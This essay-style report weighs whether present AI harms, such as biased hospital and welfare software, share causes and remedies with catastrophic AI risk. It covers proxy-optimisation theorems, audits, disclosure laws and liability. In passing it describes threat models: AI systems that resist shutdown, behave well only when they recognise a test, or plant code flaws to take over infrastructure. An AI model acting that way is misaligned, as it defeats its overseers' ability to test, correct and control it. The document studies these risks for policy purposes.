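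The health algorithm was flawed because its target left out part of what its users cared about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical result, which Hadfield-Menell later presented at the Stanford workshop, that shows why this problem might get worse as AI gets stronger. In the paper's model, the world is a list of *L* quantities, all of which a person values. True value rises with each quantity, but resources are limited, so past some point getting more of one means having less of another. Each quantity has a floor, the lowest level it can reach. The person gives a machine a simplified goal, or proxy, that includes only some of the quantities, and the machine pushes the proxy as high as it can.

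Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every quantity missing from the proxy will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the machine could reduce one of those quantities a little, use the freed resources for something the proxy includes, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

Suppose ten units of effort can be spent on two goals. True value is √*a* + √*b*, where *a* and *b* are the units spent on each goal, so each extra unit on a goal adds less than the one before. The machine's proxy is *a* alone. At the start, each goal gets four units and two units are idle.

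| Effort on *a* (measured) | Effort on *b* (unmeasured) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The machine first puts the idle units to use. This is a real improvement and brings the value close to its maximum of 4.47, which occurs at five units each. After that, the machine can raise *a* only by taking from *b*. By (9, 1) the whole gain is gone, and at (10, 0) the value is lower than if the machine had never been switched on. The measured score rises at every step, and anyone who tested the machine early would have found that it worked.

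Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in a model of a system that recommends online content. The system's designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Advertising revenue is easy to measure, although community well-being is extremely hard to measure. Overall value eventually fell below its starting level whichever two of the four the designer put into the proxy.

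Their second theorem gives two conditions that together ensure true value will fall below any given level. The first is, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The second is that at least one omitted quantity can fall low enough. Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that much depends on how low that quantity can go. In the example, *b* cannot go below zero, so true value never drops below 3.16. If the machine had started from (2, 2), where true value is only 2.83, it would have left its owner better off.

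Neth suggests a different condition, which allows for a limit to how bad things can get. The process ends worse than it began if losing all of some omitted quantity would be worse than the present situation, whatever one gained in exchange. This condition holds at (4, 4) but not at (2, 2). It seems to fit things like clean air or personal freedom, which most people have some of and would not give up completely, whatever they got in return.

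In the mathematics, *a* and *b* can stand for the well-being of different people instead of goals, as Neth notes and as Hadfield-Menell argued at the workshop. The table then shows discrimination, in which the unmeasured group loses everything it had while the operator, who sees only *a*, sees a record result. This is the best support for Brauner and Chan's claim of a common core, because the same proof covers a neglected minority and a neglected human interest.

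The hospital's software resembles this model only loosely. Medical spending is a separate quantity that tends to rise with illness, not one of several ingredients of health, and Neth treats proxies of that kind as a different case. The software also ranked patients for a limited programme rather than reallocating care indefinitely, so Black patients lost many places but not all of them. NeurIPS's summary of the reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) is favourable overall but records a similar concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings.

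Both groups could accept the theorems and still disagree, because the theorems don't establish how low the floors are or whether anyone will build a machine able to reach them. A biased ranking denies patients places in a programme, a serious but limited harm. Catastrophic-risk researchers feared a system powerful enough to eliminate human control or the conditions for human life. Present-harm researchers mostly doubted that such a system was coming, and a theorem about what it would do gave them no reason to change their minds.

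### Shared causes without shared cures

Even if both dangers come from incomplete goals, the remedies may differ. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered two remedies. One is for the machine to leave everything outside its proxy unchanged, which is hard when the list of such things is long and partly unknown. The other is for people to keep revising the proxy as they see what the machine does. In the model, revision works if the machine wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and does not interfere with their corrections.

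Neth objects that people use proxies because the real thing is hard to measure, so they may not know how to revise them. A more modest rule would be to stop the machine when things seem to be getting worse. Either remedy is practical for the hospital software, because the manufacturer can retrain it on a better target and the software cannot resist. Correction is the main difficulty with the systems that worry catastrophic-risk researchers. Such a system might resist being switched off, or might behave well only while somebody was testing it. Removing biased targets from medical software might not teach a researcher how to deal with either problem.

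The common-cause argument applies less well to harms that somebody intends. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) distinguishes alignment with the goals of whoever operates an AI system from alignment with the goals of the society it affects. A facial recognition system that a government uses to follow its critics may do exactly what the government wants. Making the system more reliable would help the government and harm the critics. The same is true of software that an employer buys to watch workers more closely. Present-harm researchers who study such cases have good reason to say that "unintended behaviour" does not describe the problem.

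Weak accountability better explains both kinds of harm. People who cannot challenge a decision are exposed whether it came from a mistake or a policy. The same would be true of people living with a dangerous system that a company released without asking them. But accountability requires different institutions in different cases. Dutch parents needed a court that would listen to them and a lawyer they could afford. Compensation and appeals would be little use after a catastrophe, so people who fear one need somebody with the power to intervene beforehand.

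Some of Brauner and Chan's proposals also suited one kind of risk better than the other. They wanted more democratic control over the supply of computing power and data, and suggested that governments monitor who uses large amounts of computing power and for what. Such monitoring could help a government find out about the most advanced models, but would be unlikely to reveal a program that sorted benefit claims. Their observation that welfare claimants had little say in the automation of welfare is more relevant to such a program, though acting on it would mean changing how public agencies buy and use software. They also asked for independent audits, and for companies to shift spending from making AI smarter to making it safer and studying its social effects.

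Their programme ended with a call for much more public money for research outside industry, and the health study supports this well. Because a team based in universities and a hospital had the data and was free to publish, it found a bias that the manufacturer had missed. Outside researchers would need the same kind of access to examine an advanced model for hidden aims.

### "Not a question of either/or"

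In October a more prominent group of signatories took up the argument. In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, Bengio, Hinton and 22 co-authors (2023), including Dragan, Russell and Brauner, wrote that it was vital both to address ongoing harms and to anticipate emerging risks. "This is not a question of either/or," they added, because present and emerging risks "often share similar mechanisms, patterns, and solutions".

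They did not spell out which mechanisms they meant, but their account of how people could lose control includes a familiar economic one. People could hand influence to AI systems without the systems plotting to get it. As AI became faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and armies might have to use it widely and cut expensive human checks to keep up with rivals that did. A Dutch official reviewing a score without knowing the reason for it is already a small example of a human check that no longer serves its purpose.

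The passage remained in the version that *Science* published in May 2024, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024). That version cites Brauner and Chan's article in *TIME* for the claim about shared mechanisms. So the later papers show that more eminent people agreed with the argument, but they add no new evidence for it. Brauner was one of the two leads on both papers.

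Their recommendations also covered the two kinds of danger unequally. They called on big technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and their list of research problems included reducing bias and considering the values of the many populations AI would affect. On regulation, though, they wanted the closest scrutiny for the few most powerful systems, trained on billion-dollar supercomputers, and as little bureaucracy as possible for "small and predictable AI models". This makes sense for catastrophic risk, but both of Brauner and Chan's cases involved fairly small programs, which the new rules would probably not have covered.

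*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a rival essay in the magazine *Noema*, accepted much of the overlap but drew the opposite conclusion about priorities. Three Montreal academics and a Google vice president (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues) wrote it in response to the extinction statement. They thought extinction by a rogue superintelligence was possible but extremely unlikely, and argued that work on present dangers would also reduce any long-term danger.

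They reasoned from how one species has wiped out another, by competing for resources, hunting it or altering the environment. AI depended on people for its chips, electricity and repairs, so it would have no interest in wiping them out until machines ran the whole chain from mines to data centres. Building that chain would take a long time, and people could intervene at every major step, or "checkpoint". Giving AI control of nuclear weapons would be another checkpoint, and would be dangerous whether or not the AI was clever. The practical defence against a superintelligence that manipulated people into helping it was to start by tackling the AI-assisted scams and disinformation that already existed.

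Richards and colleagues also argued that making extinction a global priority would take effort away from work on surveillance, biased decisions and lost jobs, because governments pass only so many laws and people can attend to only so many problems. They did not think that work on these harms would take effort away from preventing extinction. This version of the distraction claim leaves room for cooperation, since they supported some research on extinction and regretted the split between the two groups. They also gave examples of how the two aims could conflict. Limits on the open release of AI models might help prevent a dangerous system from spreading, but could also make AI less transparent and strengthen monopolies. Researchers who had to fill in questionnaires about existential risk might pay less attention to whether their models reinforced social biases.

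It is hard to defend the claim that work on catastrophic risks takes resources from work on present harms but not the reverse. If money and attention are limited, devoting them to biased software leaves less for research on systems that resist correction. Work on present harms avoids this trade-off only if it also addresses the future danger, and it does so unevenly. Better defences against fraud, for example, would make manipulation by any AI harder, but they would not reveal whether a model was behaving well only because it had recognised a test, which Bengio and colleagues listed as a research problem.

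Checkpoints are useful only if somebody is watching and is willing to stop. Brauner and Chan's account of competition gives reasons to doubt that companies would be willing, since one that sees a warning sign may carry on if a rival is about to overtake it. An AI system could also do enormous damage without controlling mines and factories. Bengio and colleagues describe one that plants flaws in computer code and later uses them to take over communications, banks or power supplies. The *Noema* essay is more persuasive about the danger of handing weapons to flawed machines, an issue on which the two groups already wanted much the same thing.

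### Did they have the same opponents?

If both groups wanted to restrain AI companies, they might have faced the same resistance. Brauner and Chan complained that private companies, because they controlled the computing power and data, decided which risks were acceptable for everyone. There was also evidence that companies used their influence against binding rules. In June 2023 *TIME* reported, citing documents it had obtained, that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's planned AI Act while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for regulation.

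Some investors rejected both sets of worries. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published "Why AI Will Save the World" that same month. He called the idea that AI would decide to kill people a category error, since AI was not alive and had no wishes. He also dismissed fears about jobs and inequality, and described efforts to keep hateful or false material out of AI output as a route to thought control. He argued that companies large and small should build AI as fast as they could.

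In the *New York Times* in September, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders sorted the debate into three factions. Their "doomsayers" feared extinction, their "reformers" wanted to deal with present harms, and their "warriors" saw AI mainly as a matter of national security and competition with other countries. Anyone who believes that the United States must stay ahead of China has a reason to oppose delays for testing, whether the tests are for bias or for the ability to help make a weapon. That would make the warriors a common opponent of the other two factions. However, Schneier and Sanders did not use this to argue for an alliance, and their headline said that all three factions craved power.

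The extinction statement complicated the picture. Its signatories included three AI chief executives, so the companies that present-harm researchers most wanted to restrain appeared to be on the catastrophic-risk side. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan had warned in May that the rules these executives proposed would strengthen their own position. Andreessen also suspected the executives' motives, though he disagreed with the three writers about almost everything else. He compared the campaign for AI regulation to Prohibition, when sincere Baptists had worked for a law that enriched bootleggers, and cast company bosses who wanted protection from competitors as the bootleggers.

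Brauner and Chan answered that most signatories, themselves included, were academics who did not work for industry. More than 100 were professors of AI. This is a good answer to the charge that the statement was an industry ploy, since it is hard to see what a computer science professor in Toronto or Beijing gains from publicity for OpenAI. It is a weaker answer to the worry about influence, because three chief executives can get a meeting with a head of government more easily than 100 professors can, and the press had put the executives' names in the headlines.

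The line between universities and companies was not always clear either. The disclosures in the 2024 *Science* paper list an adviser to Google DeepMind, a former adviser to OpenAI, the chief technology officer of the driverless-car company Mobileye and several founders of AI businesses. Dragan, one of the Berkeley academics, had joined Google DeepMind after finishing work on the manuscript. These ties help explain why a reader who already distrusted the industry, and who knew that technology fortunes paid for much catastrophic-risk research, might not be reassured by the description "mostly academics". But such ties do not make a warning false, and people who know the companies from the inside may have better grounds for alarm.

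Company employees also disagreed with one another about extinction risk. The head of Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement, while a vice president of Google co-wrote the *Noema* essay against it. The industry therefore had no single position on extinction for either group to oppose. Its interests were easier to predict when somebody proposed a particular rule. A company might welcome safety tests that only it and a few rivals could afford, but fight a law that made it compensate everyone its products had misjudged.

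## Would the same audits and disclosure rules serve both?

Audits and disclosure looked like promising areas for cooperation because both groups already wanted them. Brauner and Chan asked for independent audits in August 2023, as the pause letter had in March, and present-harm researchers had spent years carrying them out. An audit compares a system's behaviour with a stated expectation, such as a law or the maker's own claims. A disclosure rule requires a company to tell a regulator or the public about its systems, such as what its tests found or what has gone wrong, whether or not anyone else checks what it says.

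### Who examines what

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared AI audits with those in finance, food, medicine and other fields. A company's own staff carry out a first-party audit. A customer, or someone the customer hires, carries out a second-party audit, as when a city checks facial recognition software it plans to buy. A body that is supposed to be independent of both carries out a third-party audit, as when the US Food and Drug Administration reviews a medical AI tool before sale.

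The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the technology industry, uses the term "third party" more strictly, for journalists, academics and others who have no contract with the company being examined. It counts a consultancy that a company hires to examine its products as a second party. The distinction matters because a law that requires an "independent" audit may still let the company choose and pay the auditor. Raji and colleagues warn that if the company also decides what the auditor may see and can ignore the findings, the result may be no different from an internal audit.

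Auditors' access varies just as much. Some can only send a model questions and study its answers. Others can inspect its internal workings, retrain it to see what it can do, or read the developer's records of how it was built. When the hiring-software company HireVue commissioned an audit, the auditor reviewed the documents for just one of its job assessments and did not independently test its data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the result had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

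### What each group asked for

The Future of Life Institute published *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief for governments, on 12 April, three weeks after the pause letter. The brief's first recommendation was that accredited third parties audit and certify certain systems before deployment. The rule would cover general-purpose models, models trained with large amounts of computing power, and any system likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing. The brief's examples of possible harms included a credit-scoring system that discriminates against ethnic groups, and its list of things to test for included possible use in weapons. Developers would have to show that they had reduced the risks and disclose any that remained.

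The institute also wanted national agencies to record AI safety incidents, and gave a wrongful arrest caused by facial recognition as an example. At least on paper, it had classed wrongful arrests as a safety issue before Bender and Hanna cited them that August, among other harms, in criticizing talk of doomsday.

Researchers who worked on catastrophic risks described the tests in more detail but for a narrower set of dangers. In May, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed testing whether a model had dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping someone acquire weapons, and whether it was inclined to use them harmfully. Developers would test weaker models before a large training run, then test the new model during training and again before release. Bad results could delay or stop the work. The team, which included staff of Google DeepMind,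 OpenAI and Anthropic, wanted outside auditors to help judge whether a model was safe to release.

They cited Raji's work on auditing but left out risks that depend especially heavily on wider social and economic forces, and risks from models that do important jobs badly. They reasoned that testing a model reveals little about the first kind and that existing accuracy tests already suit the second. But much of what present-harm researchers study falls into these two categories, including the health algorithm and the Dutch risk profiles.

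Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* describes a plan for the present-harm side that Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at Berkeley, presented in November 2021. She wanted a national incident-reporting system to help regulators decide what to audit first, and an independent board to certify and oversee auditors. Regulators would also arrange for certified auditors to access company data. In 2023 Rumman Chowdhury, who had worked on algorithmic bias at Twitter, asked a US House committee for investment in independent auditors and legal protection for them. Consumer Reports (2023) told the US government that outside auditors should report directly to regulators, and that audits would achieve little without clear legal standards and enforcement.

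Present-harm researchers disagreed about audits. The AI Now Institute argued in 2023 that audits were displacing stronger measures, such as outright prohibitions, and that the industry liked them for this reason. A technical audit tests whether a system works as it should, but usually doesn't examine whether anyone should use it. The institute also objected that audits put the burden of finding harm on researchers and affected communities, who had the least money to do it. It disagreed more with Raji than with catastrophic-risk researchers, although she and her co-authors also thought that audits alone were unlikely to make companies accountable.

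### Two audits side by side

Suppose an employer uses software to decide whom to interview, and it selects 300 of 1,000 male applicants and 180 of 1,000 female applicants. The selection rates are 30 per cent for men and 18 per cent for women, a ratio of 0.60. Under the four-fifths guideline, which US agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. If the software still selected 300 men, it would have to select 240 women, 60 more than it did, to reach 0.80.

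The ratio does not prove that the employer broke the law, because the employer can try to show that the method picks people who will do the job well. The ratio is also unreliable for small groups. If the software selected 15 of 50 men and nine of 50 women, the ratio would again be 0.60, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

An auditor can calculate the ratio from only each applicant's sex and the software's decision. To explain the ratio, the auditor also needs the scores, the training data, and the quantity that the software predicts. Obermeyer's team had such information about the hospital software.

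Suppose a developer has promised to hold back a general-purpose model if it can complete at least 10 of 50 difficult hacking tasks. In the developer's own test the model completes six, which is below the limit. An outside team then gives it better software tools and several attempts at each task, and it completes 14. The second result is a better guide to what attackers could do with the model, since they would also have tools and time.

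Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, therefore wanted auditors experienced at drawing out the abilities of new models, and warned that a shallow audit could give false assurance. Even a thorough team may miss something. Shevlane and colleagues' list of dangerous abilities includes telling whether a test is under way, which would let a model behave differently during it. A low hacking score is less reassuring than a hiring ratio close to 1, because the ratio describes decisions the software has already made, while the score is evidence about what people, or the model itself, might do later.

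The thresholds differ too. Federal agencies set the 0.80 threshold for every employer, whereas the developer in this example chose 20 per cent for itself. There is no obvious point at which hacking skill becomes dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues suggested counting an ability as dangerous only if the model makes serious harm significantly more likely than it would otherwise be. Applying that test requires a judgment about attackers as well as a score.

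### What the two audits share

Both auditors need to be independent, and strong evidence from other fields supports this. In a two-year randomised trial that Raji and colleagues describe, environmental auditors were more accurate when their pay came from a common fund instead of the firm they were inspecting. A study of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers found that inspectors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. These incentives are the same whether the auditor is counting job applicants or hacking tasks. In either case, a regulator could choose the auditor and pay them from a fund that companies contribute to.

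Both also need access that the company cannot withdraw if it dislikes the findings. Companies object that this would expose trade secrets, but Raji and colleagues point out that NIST, the US standards agency, tests facial recognition through a special interface that protects the companies' models. A similar interface might be enough for the first round of hacking tests, though a team that wanted to retrain the model or study its internal workings would need more access.

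Outside researchers also need legal protection. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers studying how it delivered advertisements, and Instagram threatened German auditors with legal action. A researcher who tests whether a public chatbot will help with a cyberattack may also break the company's terms of use. The AI Now Institute, despite its doubts about audits, supported a safe harbour that would shield good-faith researchers from anti-hacking charges. A single law could protect all these researchers at very little cost to governments.

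A single rule on publication would be harder to apply to both kinds of risk. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.60 without endangering anybody, but a full account of how testers got a model to complete hacking tasks might help criminals do the same. Raji and colleagues proposed a register of all audit reports, with summaries available either to everyone or only to people whose requests pass vetting. They wanted to protect trade secrets, but the same arrangement would suit reports on dangerous abilities. Anderljung and colleagues likewise wanted auditors to publish their results or send them to a regulator, while taking care not to spread dangerous information.

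### Where they part

An auditor can usually learn most about hiring software after employers have started to use it, because the result depends on who applies and how each employer uses the scores. The audit also has to be repeated. Successive audits of Facebook found that it was still discriminating in job and housing advertisements after it had said it would stop. The hacking test has to happen earlier, because a developer cannot get the copies back once it has released a model for anyone to download, and thieves could steal a model even before its release.

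The audits also need people with different expertise. A statistician and an employment lawyer could handle the first, but the second would need security specialists, and a test of biological dangers would need biologists. Experts consulted for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) mostly favoured outside assessment, but several doubted that existing firms knew enough about chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Some expected outside assessment to work better for risks such as cyberattacks than for broad effects on society.

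Audits for present harms and for catastrophic risks would also differ in whose complaints the auditor hears. Job applicants are identifiable, and groups that represent them can suggest what to measure, which can change the result. NIST tested facial recognition for years without comparing error rates between demographic groups. It began to do so after Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's "Gender Shades" study, and NIST then found that some software misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. A cyberattack on a power grid could harm everyone who uses electricity, so no particular group has the same claim to shape the test. Governments would probably speak for the public, which would bring in security agencies that many present-harm researchers distrust.

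Incident reports raise a similar problem. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, advised Congress to require companies to report AI harms and near misses above some threshold of severity, scale or frequency. It argued that the first steps against AI's current failings and its future risks could be very similar. For catastrophic risks, reports of near misses are the most valuable, because nobody can wait to learn from a series of catastrophes. Discrimination is harder to catch this way, because a rejected job applicant seldom knows that software treated her unfairly, and losing one interview would fall below most severity thresholds. A reporting system would catch such cases only if it added them up. Public complaints would not reliably fill the gap, because people in poor and minority neighbourhoods often complain less about other problems, such as the state of their streets.

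### How much one law could require

One law could set up most of what both audits need, including accreditation, pay and access for auditors, protection for outside researchers, a register of results, and a place to report incidents. Accredited auditors would also need training, since Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time about how to apply the rules. But the law would have to set separate tests, deadlines and pass marks for hiring software and for the most capable models.

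A general duty to "audit for risk" would be worse than two specific ones. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires large online platforms to arrange audits covering systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights, and the AI Now Institute feared that such a broad standard would let auditors concentrate on whatever threatened the company least. If a law let an AI developer choose between measuring bias and testing for dangerous abilities, the developer could pick the one it expected to pass. Raji and colleagues recommended asking narrow questions based on existing law, such as whether an advertising platform violates the Fair Housing Act. This approach works for discrimination, which has been illegal for decades. Before 2023, hardly any law addressed how capable a model could be, so catastrophic-risk researchers had to ask legislators to set a standard as well as require audits.

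### The law in 2026

The EU has come closest to putting both kinds of duty in one law, though in different chapters. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Hiring software comes under the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

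In the United States, the states have mostly written separate laws for the two kinds of risk.

| Rule | Covers | What companies must examine or disclose | Outside audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules and code for general-purpose AI | The most capable models | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation; other large-scale risks, including to fundamental rights, where relevant | Usually, for developers who sign the code |
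| EU rules for high-risk systems | Software for hiring, credit, public benefits and similar uses | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including biased data | Seldom; makers of hiring software assess themselves |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The largest developers' most advanced models | Risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain causes; critical safety incidents | No, but developers must disclose their use of outside evaluators |
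| New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023 | Software for hiring and promotion | Selection ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity | Yes, every year |
| Illinois's employment law, in force since January 2026 | AI in employment decisions | The fact that the employer is using AI | No |
| California's privacy rules, with duties on automated decisions from January 2027 | Significant decisions about consumers, including employment | Privacy risks, the use of automation and how it reached a decision | No |

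A New York State law similar to SB 53 takes effect in January 2027. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination that required assessments of the effects of automated decisions, but postponed it the following year.

The hiring software in the example would therefore need an outside audit in New York City but not in most of the country. Even there, the employer would have to publish the ratio of 0.60 but could keep using the software, because the city's law sets no minimum ratio. Applicants would have to rely on ordinary discrimination law, and the federal government has been withdrawing support for the part most relevant here, which covers unequal results. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the federal hiring guidelines containing the four-fifths rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The department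 objected that the guidelines made employers liable for unequal results whatever their likely intent, and so pressed them to discriminate by race.

OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has since removed the guidelines from its regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against private employers, planned to rescind its version in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that courts can still hold employers liable for unequal results, since the opinion does not have the force of law. But an auditor who reports a ratio of 0.60 may soon have no current commission guideline to compare it with.

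Rules for the most capable models have been moving in the other direction, although developers still set many of the thresholds. SB 53 requires developers to publish their thresholds and describe how they assess them, but it does not set any figures itself. These choices have received little outside scrutiny. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer at 10 per cent on third-party vetting of its test methods, because it had promised only to involve outside experts "as needed" at a later stage. SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, but it does not give independent researchers the safe harbour that those studying present harms and those studying catastrophic risks could both use.

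Many employers now build or buy hiring tools that run on general-purpose models, so the two sets of rules increasingly apply to the same technology. A developer in California can satisfy SB 53 without checking how its model ranks men's and women's job applications. The employer can measure any disparity but may not be able to find out what caused it. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this by requiring developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build products on them technical documentation that includes the models' capabilities and limitations.

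## Would the same liability and licensing laws serve both?

An audit can show that an AI system is dangerous, but a liability law is needed to make the developer pay for the damage, and a licensing law to keep the system off the market. People working on present harms and people working on catastrophic risks both asked for such laws in 2023, and one catastrophic-risk organisation took its proposals directly from present-harm researchers.

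### Borrowed proposals

The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the extinction statement, published a one-page paper endorsing three existing proposals about present harms, all of which it thought would also make advanced AI safer. The paper is undated, but it quotes a brief that Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023) covered on 14 April 2023, and it calls the EU's AI Act "proposed". The center therefore wrote it after mid-April 2023, and almost certainly before the Act became law in 2024.

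Two of the proposals came from that brief, which the AI Now Institute published with researchers from several other organisations and more than 50 signatories. Its writers included Timnit Gebru, who had objected to the pause letter two weeks earlier, and Alex Hanna, who would soon criticise talk of doomsday in *Scientific American*.

The brief addressed a gap in the draft AI Act. Most of the Act's duties applied to "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, but a general-purpose model has no single use. The European Commission's first draft effectively exempted the developers of such models. A later version covered them but exempted those who ruled out all high-risk uses in the model's instructions, unless they had good reason to expect misuse.

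Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) argued in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* that letting developers shed responsibility through a disclaimer creates a dangerous loophole. A large developer could keep the profits while smaller businesses that built on its model became responsible for training data they could not inspect. Gebru and her colleagues wanted the law to apply from data collection onwards and to define general purpose AI broadly enough to cover statistical models that people adapt to predict health risks or allocate welfare benefits. Those models are close to the software in Brauner and Chan's two cases.

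The center gave separate reasons why each proposal would serve each aim.

| Proposal | Origin | Benefit for present harms | Benefit for catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for AI harms | AI Now brief | Redress for misinformation and biased decisions | Developers have a reason to put safety first |
| Scrutiny of development, including training data | AI Now brief | Less bias, and no profit from unpaid use of copyrighted work | Fewer systems with the wrong goals, and slower progress in AI capabilities |
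| Human oversight | EU's proposed AI Act | People can catch biased or false output | People can detect and disable hazardous systems |

The measure in the second row serves two different aims. Gebru and colleagues wanted developers to answer for their data. The center also hoped that checking the data would slow "the dangerous pace of AI capabilities research". A developer that documented its data carefully and quickly would meet the first aim without slowing down. Human oversight is the weakest of the three, since the hospital doctors in Obermeyer's study corrected very little of the bias, and a person with an off switch may not be able to stop a system that resists.

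AI Now seems never to have replied to the paper, so whether it welcomed the endorsement is unknown. The Future of Life Institute had also included liability in its recommendations that April, which made it one of the most widely shared requests of 2023.

### How liability deters, and where it stops

Liability compensates victims, but it can also prevent harm if companies think ahead. Suppose a company can afford to pay $20 million in damages and expects its hiring software to bring a discrimination claim for that amount, with an even chance that the claim succeeds. The expected cost is $10 million, so the company has a financial reason to spend up to that much on avoiding the discrimination.

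Now suppose a firm worth $50 billion is about to release a model that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the firm cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected liability is $50 billion divided by 10,000, or $5 million. If a precaution costing $6 million would remove the risk, a firm that cared only about money would not buy it. It would also have twice as much financial reason to avoid the discrimination claim as to avoid the catastrophe.

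Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has written most about this problem. In Noema he gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation would bankrupt the company responsible and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, and beyond that point the company has no financial reason to prevent greater harm. If the system killed everyone, no one would be left to bring a lawsuit.

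The $10 million figure for the discrimination claim is also optimistic, because it assumes that the rejected applicants find out and sue. If only one group in ten went to court, the expected cost would fall to $1 million. Liability therefore works best on harms that victims can see and prove and that the defendant can afford. Much of what worries either group is outside that range, because victims can't see or prove the present harms and defendants couldn't pay for the catastrophic ones. Requiring that applicants be told about the software would help with the first problem but not with the $10 trillion case.

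According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, US law also requires victims to prove negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes replacing this requirement with strict liability, which already makes people who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger pay for the injuries they cause, even if they were careful. The nearest equivalent in discrimination law is the liability for unequal results that the federal government has been trying to abandon. Strict liability would make both kinds of case easier to win, but it would not raise the $5 million, because the firm's wealth limits that figure.

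### Insurance and punitive damages

One fix is to require developers to buy insurance. Weil was due to propose at Harvard College in February 2026 that the required cover grow with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. If the firm in the example had to carry $200 billion of cover, victims could collect $250 billion, and the expected payment would rise from $5 million to $25 million, which is still only 2.5 per cent of the expected harm. The larger benefit might be that an insurer with that much at stake would want to inspect the model before covering it.

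Weil's more ambitious fix, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, is to use punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation for the victim's losses. These would "pull forward" the liability that no court could collect after a catastrophe. When an AI system caused a smaller accident of a related kind, its developer would pay extra for the disaster it had risked. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* describes the aim as making companies expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

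In the example, $995 million of expected harm is missing from the firm's calculations. Suppose the model also has a 1 in 20 chance of a lesser accident, such as breaking into another company's network, with the same cause as the disaster. A court would then have to award 20 times the missing sum in punitive damages, or about $20 billion, which the firm could pay. But if the lesser accident had only a 1 in 100 chance, the award would have to be about $100 billion, twice what the firm is worth. With these figures, the method works only if the lesser accident is at least 200 times as likely as the disaster.

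According to the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that some dangers may give no such warning. He also concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that companies might remove the warnings but not the danger. For instance, a developer could train its agents to stop committing small, visible break-ins without learning anything about their hidden aims. He would therefore base the award on how far preventing the small accident also reduces the large risk. Competition creates another gap, because a laboratory that pulls ahead may push its rivals to be careless, and no court could reasonably hold it liable for their accidents.

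Weil's punitive damages pose a more basic difficulty for anyone hoping to unite the two groups, because the court would have to decide how likely the catastrophe was. If it chose 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, the $20 billion award would shrink to about $200 million. Present-harm researchers who think the chance is negligible would say the right award was close to nothing. The two groups could agree on compensation for victims without resolving their disagreement about the probability of catastrophe, but a jury would have to consider that question to award punitive damages.

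Other people who worry about advanced AI expect less of the courts. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung regard liability mainly as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate properly. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*.

Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI told a US Senate forum on 8 November 2023 that the law should adjust its timing to whether a harm can be remedied (Arnold 2023, *AI Insight Forum*). Arnold recommended rewarding companies for quickly finding and fixing harms that can be contained and remedied, and imposing duties before release for harms that cannot. Under this useful division, most discrimination would belong mainly to the first category, though a lost career is hard to restore, and loss of control would clearly belong to the second.

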